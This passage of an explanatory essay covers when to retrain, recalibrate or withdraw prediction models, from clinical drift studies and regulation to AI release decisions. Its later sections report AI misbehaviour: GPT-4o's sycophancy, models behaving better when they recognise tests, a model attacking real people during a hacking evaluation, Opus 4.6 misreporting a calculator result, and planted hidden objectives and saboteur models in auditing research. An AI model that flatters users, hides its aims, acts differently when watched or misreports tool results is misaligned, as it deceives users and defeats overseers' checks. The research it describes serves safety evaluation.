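A change in case mix may not require any repair. If a model is already as accurate as possible for complex patients and their share grows, its average error rises, but a new model would do no better. If complex patients were rare in the training data, adding more examples of them may help, as adding data on older patients did for the intensive-care model.

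### Weighing the cost of retraining against the cost of errors

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compare the total cost of different decisions over a period. Suppose a model makes $N$ predictions at each time step, each error costs $e$, and each retraining costs $c$. Over $T$ steps with $R$ retrainings, the total is

$$C = eN\Bigl(\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t\Bigr), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

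Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is the error rate of the model in use at step $t$. For a given ratio $\alpha$, retraining costs as much as getting every prediction wrong for $\alpha$ time steps.

In an invented example, a company's model makes 1,000 predictions a day, and each error costs €10. Retraining costs €50,000, so $\alpha$ is 5 days. The new model would make 20 fewer errors a day, saving €200 a day, so retraining would pay for itself after 250 days. If the company plans to replace the whole system in six months, it shouldn't retrain. It also shouldn't retrain if the new model's advantage would shrink steadily to nothing over a year, because the total saving would be only €36,500.

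Now suppose the company first spends €3,000 on a diagnosis and finds that a renamed column causes 15 of the 20 extra errors. Repairing the column costs €2,000.

| Action | Cost | Saved in 365 days | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without a diagnosis | €50,000 | €73,000 | €23,000 |
| Find the fault and repair it | €5,000 | €54,750 | €49,750 |
| Find the fault, repair it and retrain too | €55,000 | €73,000 | €18,000 |
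| Find no fault, then retrain | €53,000 | €73,000 | €20,000 |

The diagnosis and repair recover their cost in 34 days. After that, retraining is no longer worthwhile, because it would remove only five more errors a day and take 1,000 days to recover its cost. The table shows a favorable case for retraining, in which a new model could work around the broken column completely.

The company doesn't know in advance whether it will find a fault. If the chance of finding one is $p$, a diagnosis is worth its cost when

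$$49{,}750\,p + 20{,}000\,(1-p) > 23{,}000$$

which holds when $p$ is above about 10%. With cheaper retraining, the threshold would be higher. If retraining cost only €1,000, the company would do better to retrain at once than to pay €3,000 for a diagnosis, provided that the new model really did remove all 20 errors.

### Forecasting whether a new model will pay

The hard part of this calculation is predicting future error rates, both for the current model and for models that don't exist yet. Regol and colleagues' method, UPF, forecasts them from a short history of models trained at different times and tested on later data. A simple regression predicts a model's error rate from when it was trained, when it is used, the gap between the two, and how much the data have shifted. At each step, UPF estimates the range of total costs of retraining now and of keeping the current model, taking future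 decisions into account. It then chooses the option with the lower 95th percentile of cost, to guard against unexpectedly high costs.

They tested UPF on five real datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photographs, and on two artificial ones. They compared it with three drift detectors, which trigger retraining whenever the data or errors change enough, and three versions of CARA, an earlier method that accounts for costs. They also calculated the best schedule possible with perfect knowledge of the future. The table shows the average number of retrainings and the total cost for the electricity data, with $eN$ set to 1.

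| Method | Expensive retraining ($\alpha = 0.9$) | Cheap retraining ($\alpha = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, a drift detector | 1.0 retrainings, cost 3.27 | 1.0 retrainings, cost 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 retrainings, cost 2.78 | 0.3 retrainings, cost 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 retrainings, cost 2.69 | 2.5 retrainings, cost 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.0 retrainings, cost 2.68 | 5.6 retrainings, cost 1.93 |

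The drift detector behaves the same way whatever retraining costs, whereas UPF adapts to the cost. Even so, when retraining was cheap, UPF retrained less than half as often as it should have.

Over the full range of costs, UPF had the lowest total on six of the seven datasets. The paper's text says it had the lowest total on all seven, but its results show CARA slightly ahead on flight delays. UPF's advantage over the next-best method varied greatly. It scored 3.05 against 3.74 on wildlife photographs, but 0.1293 against 0.1294 on fake Yelp reviews. Even perfect foresight would have lowered the Yelp score only to 0.1275, so the timing of retraining hardly mattered there.

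Regol and colleagues also prove that if models trained at successive steps never differ by more than $L$ in error rate on the same data, the best schedule contains at most $T-\sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrainings. Suppose a team starts the year with a new model, decides each month whether to retrain it, and estimates $L$ at half a percentage point. If $\alpha$ is 0.67, the limit is 12 − 11.6, or about 0.4, so the best schedule includes no retraining that year.

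UPF only compares retraining with keeping the model, and doesn't identify the cause of a change in performance. Its forecast also assumes that past patterns will continue, which would be false if a data feed had just broken. But its cost formula can compare any number of repairs if the team can estimate what each would cost and how many errors would remain.

### Recalibrating or refitting

For models that predict probabilities, recalibration is often the cheapest repair. It leaves the model as it is and adjusts its output. A common form is

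$$\text{new log odds} = a + b \times \text{old log odds}$$

Changing only the intercept $a$ raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk. Changing the slope $b$ as well spreads the predicted risks out or draws them together. As long as $b$ is positive, patients stay in the same order, so recalibration can't fix a model's poor ranking.

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, shows when recalibration is useful. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By 2011, 2.8% died but the model predicted 7.6%. Dividing every patient's predicted odds of death by about three would roughly correct the average. A predicted risk of 20% would then become about 8%.

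Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test that chooses the simplest adequate update. It allows for the uncertainty that comes from a small sample of new cases. In simulations, it generally made these choices:

- no update when the population had not changed;
- no update or modest recalibration when the case mix had changed;
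- a new intercept when the outcome rate had changed;
- refitting the whole model when the link between predictors and outcomes had changed.

These updates calibrated the models at least as well as more complex ones did. In a case study of two models for American veterans' hospitals, small samples led the test to recommend updates that may have been too simple. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) reported at a conference that the strategy gave better-calibrated predictions than either never updating or refitting every year. The amount and timing of the updates differed between regression models, random forests and neural networks, so one schedule may not suit all of a hospital's models.

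Refitting can make a model worse because it estimates more numbers than a smaller repair does from the same data. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) studied a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. Mortality fell from 17.8% in the original data to 13.2% in the later data. Each quarter brought about 456 new patients and 60 deaths. Adjusting the intercept requires estimating one number, while refitting requires estimating 15, or one for every four deaths in a quarter. The study tested each update on the following quarter's patients.

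| Strategy | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Adjust the intercept every quarter | 0.113 | 0.605 |
| Refit every quarter on the latest quarter | 0.118 | 0.570 |
| Refit every quarter on the latest eight quarters | 0.113 | 0.602 |

Refitting the model on one quarter's data made it rank patients worse than leaving it unchanged. With eight quarters of data, refitting did about as well as adjusting one number. The original model was poor at ranking patients, so the results may not apply to models whose performance could worsen or improve more.

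Other clinical studies support the same conclusion. In Vergouwe (2017), a full revision of a prostate cancer model looked significantly better than the original but had overfitted the new sample, learning some of its noise. The update selected by a test adjusted only the intercept and did not overfit. In simulations where the event rate stayed constant, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updated models were slightly less well calibrated than one left alone.

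Refitting is sometimes the right first step. If the link between individual predictors and the outcome has changed substantially, recalibration can't correct it, so the review *Learning from drops* advises re-estimating some or all of the predictors' effects. Diagnosing the cause of the change helps most when the sample is too small for a statistical test to show whether recalibration is enough. For example, a hospital that knows a new treatment has halved deaths among patients with one condition can revise that part of the model and leave the rest.

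### When a model's use has changed the outcomes

A useful model can make the data later used to retrain it misleading. Suppose a hospital's model identifies 100 patients at high risk, of whom 40 would die without extra treatment. Doctors provide that treatment and save 20 of the 40. The recorded death rate is now 20%, and a model retrained on the records learns to predict this lower risk for similar patients. If doctors then treat such patients less urgently, deaths will rise towards 40 per 100 again. Recalibrating the model to the recorded death rate would cause the same problem.

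Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated this with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They set a mortality model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. After a single retraining, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. A mortality model created after the hospital had already used a model for kidney injury lost 8% to 15%, because preventing kidney injuries also prevented some deaths.

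The size of the loss depended on how effective the treatment was and how often doctors followed the predictions. Hospitals rarely know either in advance, so the simulation shows that retraining can do serious harm but doesn't establish how often it does. The study found no updating method that worked in every setting.

Whether to recalibrate a model that seems to overpredict deaths depends on why deaths have fallen. If surgery has become safer for everyone, as may have happened with EuroSCORE, the hospital should recalibrate. If deaths have fallen because doctors act on the model's warnings, recalibrating could remove the warnings that keep patients alive. The gap between predicted and observed death rates looks the same in both cases, so the hospital needs to know how doctors used the model.

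Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that health systems track the patients affected by predictions. These records can't show what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, but a team can use them to check whether an apparent decline in performance is concentrated among patients whose care the model influenced. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) also reports the researchers' advice to simulate a model's updating strategy at each site before using it there.

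### Retraining on a schedule without a diagnosis

There is a serious case for retraining every month without diagnosing the decline. A team could test each new version on recent cases held out from training and keep the old version unless the new one does better. The test would catch many harmful updates, including refits like those of the lung-transplant model on a single quarter's data.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) gives the best evidence for retraining on a schedule. It compares retraining policies on simulated streams of 10,000 cases in which the link between inputs and outcomes changes halfway through. One policy retrains on a fixed schedule, another when recent errors exceed a threshold, and a third when ADWIN detects a change in the errors. Each policy could retrain up to 5, 10 or 20 times. The table shows average accuracy after the change.

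| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The threshold policy often used its retrainings on random noise before the real change came, while ADWIN tended to miss gradual changes. The schedule did worse with recurring changes, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the model also learned a little from every new case, no policy was meaningfully better than never retraining in full.

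However, the experiment's conditions favored retraining on a schedule. The relationship between the inputs and the outcome really had changed, the labels were correct and immediate, and no data feed was broken, so a diagnosis could not have led to a better repair than retraining. Dasari also used only simple linear models. His results are good evidence against retraining at every alarm, but they provide little evidence about the value of finding a cause.

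Other comparisons favour more selective updating. *Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model* (Davis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) used records of 90,295 heart procedures to compare annual retraining with a strategy that monitored performance and chose the type of update accordingly. Annual retraining updated the model five times, while the monitored strategy retrained it once and recalibrated it twice. For every 100 kidney injuries that the original model predicted, 75 occurred, compared with 94 for the annually retrained model and 101 for the monitored one. The original model's errors made most of the 18 hospital regions look better than they were.

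In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) applied a similar idea to nine years of American loans. Their rule recalibrates the model when the inputs have changed moderately and the probabilities have become inaccurate, and retrains it when the inputs have changed a lot. They counted each recalibration as 1 unit of cost and each retraining as 5. Retraining every year used 45 units and gave an average AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.608 with no updates. Their rule used 12 units and reached 0.641, about 62% of the improvement for 27% of the cost. But they chose the rule's thresholds using the same nine years of data, which a lender making decisions at the time could not have done.

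Results from computing are mixed too. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) studied forecasts of computer capacity and found that retraining only after detecting drift avoided at least half of the monthly retrainings. However, monthly retraining gave substantially better forecasts for one machine. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found the two approaches about equally accurate.

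These studies compare retraining schedules with rules that trigger retraining based on errors or changes in the data. None tests whether adding explanations helps a team make better updates. The targeted insurance update comes closer, but it matched full retraining without clearly outperforming it. The evidence for diagnosis is therefore stronger when retraining is the wrong repair, as with a broken data feed, than when retraining would work anyway.

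Retraining on a schedule and testing each new version on held-out data is a sensible default when outcomes arrive quickly, retraining and validation require few resources, and the team can easily return to the old version. Engineering can help meet these conditions. One Booking.com team cut the training time of an important model from seven hours to less than one without losing performance. The company also found systems that nobody retrained regularly. These had beaten simple baselines when new, but most no longer did.

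The test can detect a fault only if the test cases don't share it. If the recent X-rays come from the same ward with the same printed letter, a model that relies on the letter will pass. If doctors' responses to a model have lowered the recorded deaths in both the training and test data, a new model that learns the lower risks will score well. In both cases, the team needs to understand where its data come from, however often it retrains.

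### What regulators ask of an update

Regulation can make retraining cost much more than the computing time alone. In the United States, a manufacturer that changes a medical device may have to apply again for permission to sell it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers avoid this for changes they have planned in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI.

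According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a predetermined change control plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one, but that some modifications still require one. For example, if a plan covers recalibrating a risk score each year but not adding a new input, a diagnosis that points to recalibration could save the manufacturer an application.

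The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. Providers must monitor each system's performance throughout its life. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

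Most of these duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. The main requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

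For a routine update, the FDA's change control plans and the AI Act's modification rules require evidence that the updated system is safe and works as intended. Manufacturers can supply this evidence by testing the system, and they don't have to explain what caused a performance change before making the update.

Once the AI Act's postponed duties apply, a provider that learns that its high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate the causes. American quality rules for medical devices also require manufacturers to look for the causes when a device fails to meet its specifications. These rules don't prescribe an explanation method, so server logs or a corrected data field could be as useful as an analysis of the model's internal workings. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but that explanation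 covers the system's role in one decision, not why its performance has changed.

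## What explanations add to a decision to release or withdraw a model

A company can withdraw a model without knowing why it got worse, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, which ran in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that most tests before the release looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the new version generally liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between favorable test and trial results and a few people's impressions, and it released the update.

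The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see there was a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On 2 May, OpenAI published an early assessment of what had caused the sycophancy. During training, the model had learned to write answers that scored well on a weighted set of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

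OpenAI could justify the withdrawal without this explanation because the harm was visible and the company could restore an older version without the problem. The cause mattered more for the next update, because the rollback had removed the good changes along with the bad ones. Even then, OpenAI could look for the cause without studying the model's internal workings. For three suspected changes, it could train eight versions, one for each combination, and test each for sycophancy.

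OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the measurements look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions.

### Why good behaviour in a test may not be enough

Bad behaviour can be reason enough to withdraw a model, but good behaviour in a test supports a release only if the model will behave the same way in use. A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better in the test than in use. This resembles the shortcut in the X-ray example, where a printed letter made the model look accurate until another hospital used it.

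Suppose a model never acts harmfully in situations it classifies as tests, but does so in 5% of other situations. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests, it will act harmfully in 0.5% of all tests. If it misclassifies 2% of similar real situations as tests, it will act harmfully in 4.9% of those real situations, almost ten times as often.

Anthropic withheld some test results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent real situations. The tests tempted the model to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In a passage from the model's system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic says the model often wrote that it was in a test and probably recognised other tests without mentioning it.

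Explanations can make harmful behaviour in a test harder to dismiss. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

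### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something harmful, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It did nothing harmful in any of them, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had acted harmfully in about 11%. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic needed to find out whether the model had improved or had only become better at recognising tests.

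Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers looked for the answer in the model's activations. They began with four sparse-autoencoder features that had become more active on such tests during training. One responded to fake or suspicious content, and another to fiction. The researchers added six related features and four patterns calculated from pairs of prompts. One pattern, for example, was the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those for "The following is a real scenario". They then suppressed each of the 14 features and patterns in turn while the model worked through the scenarios.

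| Type of scenario | Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was in a test | Harmful actions, unaltered | Harmful actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the pattern |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features on the invented temptations. This reduced stated awareness less and never led to a harmful action, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself to cause one. The researchers suppressed the random features as strongly as the ten chosen features, but the control did not match the strength used for the four patterns from prompt pairs, which varied.

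The results suggest that evaluation awareness accounted for some of the model's good behaviour. If this awareness accounted for all of the improvement over Sonnet 4, suppressing it completely should have returned the rates to Sonnet 4's levels. On the invented temptations, the most effective patterns raised the rate to 8% or 9%, too close to Sonnet 4's 11% to distinguish with 100 scenarios. The sabotage scenarios are better evidence of real improvement, because Sonnet 4 had acted harmfully in more than 40% of them and the altered Sonnet 4.5 did so in one or a few of 50. But the suppression may have removed only part of the awareness.

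The alteration may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the altered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when an unaltered model acts harmfully. Anthropic acknowledges that the model might simply have reasoned less well.

The researchers then checked whether the four original features mattered when nobody interfered with them. They collected 1,000 answers from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, since the final version mentioned tests too often for this analysis. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which ones were harmful. Evaluation awareness, as measured by these features, therefore explained only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

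Another technique needed only the scores that two versions of the model gave to each possible next word. For each word, the researchers calculated

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a word that scores 2 in the old version and 3 in the new one gets a score of 4, which exaggerates the difference between the versions. When the researchers exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests more often and earlier, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may represent the possibility of a test even when it doesn't mention one. The exaggerated model was also blunter with users who got facts wrong, which hints that training against sycophancy could eventually make a model rude.

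### Measuring awareness that a model does not state

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. One test gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to retire it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning in one run never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

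To measure how often this happens, the researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a response as showing awareness if a grading program found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the program 97% of the time. This agreement shows that the program graded the descriptions correctly, but not that the descriptions were true.

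Nobody can observe what the model really took the situation to be. The researchers therefore checked whether their measure rose and fell when it should:

- **Tests and real use.** The measure should be higher in tests. It was above 5% in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. It was 4% in 50 conversations from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code.
- **Steering.** Adding a pattern for "undergoing testing" to the activations should raise the measure, and subtracting it should lower it. Both happened in all six tests that the researchers tried.
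- **Realistic wording.** Rewriting a test to look like a real request should lower the measure. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The realistic wording is the most convincing check, because the researchers changed only what the user wrote. Steering is partly circular if the descriptions come from the same activations the researchers altered. The comparison with real use is based on only 50 conversations. The 4% represents two of them, both about designing tests, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A test with a rate just above 5% may therefore be no different from real use.

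The percentages also depend on the number of tokens sampled. If descriptions wrongly mentioned a test for one token in 1,000, about 5% of responses would count as aware, because 50 tokens are sampled from each response. The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the share of responses in which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because the sampled tokens often missed the short passage where it did so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

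A simpler approach would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. But the question might lead it to notice clues it had missed, and a deceptive model might lie.

Newer models more often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure doesn't show whether the model believed this, or whether considering the possibility changed its behavior.

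Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it measures something narrower. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. Of the transcripts, 43% scored 6 or higher, meaning that signs of awareness inside the model seemed connected to a particular choice it made. Three earlier models had figures between 32% and 36%.

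cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is important for a release decision. If awareness only makes a model mention the test before doing what it would have done anyway, the test results still hold. Suppressing awareness and repeating the tests, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, is one way to find out.

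### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can't easily tell whether an internal investigation of a real model has reached the right answer, but they can plant a fault in a model and check whether the investigators find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted a hidden objective in a language model. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit biases left out of this second stage, so it had learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models supposedly score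 highly.

Four teams then tried to identify the model's objective, and three succeeded. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only submit prompts and read the answers. This suggests that deeper access helped, although only one team lacked it. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, we can't tell from this result how much the tools for examining the model's internals contributed.

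In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the effects of the tools more carefully by giving an AI agent the same kind of model and varying which tools it could use. Agents with natural language autoencoders sometimes found the model's objective without access to any training data, which agents had not done reliably with earlier tools. The autoencoders also helped agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case.

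Access to more data could also make an audit less successful. Agents that could search everything did worse than agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, because they expected the fault to come from later training and mostly looked there. The first-stage data contained the invented documents, which a simple search for "reward model" could find almost immediately. Agents with that data gained nothing from the autoencoders.

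Several features of this comparison favour the autoencoders. The researchers changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, the kind autoencoders provide. The change was justified because the old rule undervalued correct reports, but it makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones. The part of the autoencoder that writes descriptions also started as a copy of the faulty model, so it may have learned about the biases from its own training. Its descriptions would still help an auditor find the objective, but they would be weaker evidence that the model was representing the biases when it gave a particular answer. The choice of layer also mattered, because autoencoders that read a later layer described individual biases but not the objective behind them.

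*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The sample is small, and an audit that caught only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The saboteurs were also easy to catch because the researchers had not trained them to hide their sabotage.

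Other researchers have tried to make planted faults more varied. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty, that the models do not reveal when asked. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides an open copy of the reward-bias model, so people outside Anthropic can test their own tools on it.

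It is unclear how well success with planted faults predicts success with natural ones. Some planted faults are unusually easy to find, as in the models whose narrow fine-tuning left readable traces in their activations. The reward-bias model and GPT-4o both learned to satisfy a flawed reward, but the reward-bias model's fault has a single origin in documents that name it, so an investigator can recognise the answer. GPT-4o's sycophancy probably came from several changes that had each looked beneficial, and its training data may not have included a document describing the combination. Investigators in a planted-fault study also usually have reason to suspect that something is wrong, while a company preparing a release may not.

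### What internal evidence has changed in practice

Developers' published accounts of their models show that internal evidence can change a release decision, lead to a repair before release, or simply appear in the documentation.

It is hard to find cases where an explanation clearly changed a decision to release or withdraw a model. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update because of how the model behaved. For Sonnet 4.5, the suppression experiments supported a release by giving Anthropic some reassurance that the model's good behaviour was not just a reaction to tests. Anthropic has not shown that it would have delayed the model if the results had been worse. With Haiku 4.5, the company changed how much weight it gave to a set of tests, but the evidence was mainly what the model had written, not what happened inside it.

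Internal evidence has been more useful for deciding how to fix a model. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, researchers found malformed training pairs that developers could correct. The example would be stronger if Anthropic had reported how often the model switched languages before and after correcting the data.

An explanation can also show how serious a fault is. In another test of Opus 4.6, researchers asked for a calculation whose answer was 491 and rigged the model's calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. It might have been planning to deceive the user, or it might have trusted its own arithmetic. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator. The descriptions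 referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the calculator's result. An analysis of how the model's features affect one another also found that the model's earlier answer had outweighed the calculator's.

The behaviour is a fault under either explanation, because the user doesn't learn that the calculator gave a different answer. But a plan to deceive could affect many other tasks, so it would be a stronger reason to delay a release. If the model only gave more weight to its own answer than to the calculator's, the developer could train it to report such differences and then test it with other rigged tools.

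Many other findings appear in system cards without a stated effect on a decision. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use. It says this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far, but calls it a trend to watch. Auditors of Claude Mythos Preview used natural language autoencoders and found signs that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge its work, which its written answer did not mention. Such reports help outsiders compare successive models, but they don't show what result would have been bad enough to delay a release. Developers could make them more useful by setting that threshold before the tests.

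### Anthropic's change of priorities

Supporters of internal investigations can point to Sonnet 4.5. A behavioural test alone would have recorded zero harmful actions, but the investigation showed that this score depended partly on the model recognising the test. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic recommended making such white-box audits a standard part of pre-release safety testing. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind names the investigation as one of the cases that influenced how his team chooses its research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025 that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks towards solving practical safety problems.

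Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them down into interpretable parts. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what led to an answer. Another reason is that AI systems have caused real security incidents, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

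These are good reasons to want internal tools, but they don't show that the tools are reliable. A common argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI could easily produce reassuring text but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* replies that this argument holds tests of behaviour to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has fundamental problems of its own. Examples include the false details in autoencoder descriptions and the planted objectives that agents missed even with internal tools.

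Lindsey takes a position between the two. Anthropic is starting to base its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An alarm from such a monitor can be a good reason to hold a model back while people investigate, because they can check the alarm against the model's behaviour, its training data or a second method. If the monitor finds nothing, the developer has no specific claim to check and still needs to test the model's behaviour under realistic conditions before releasing it.
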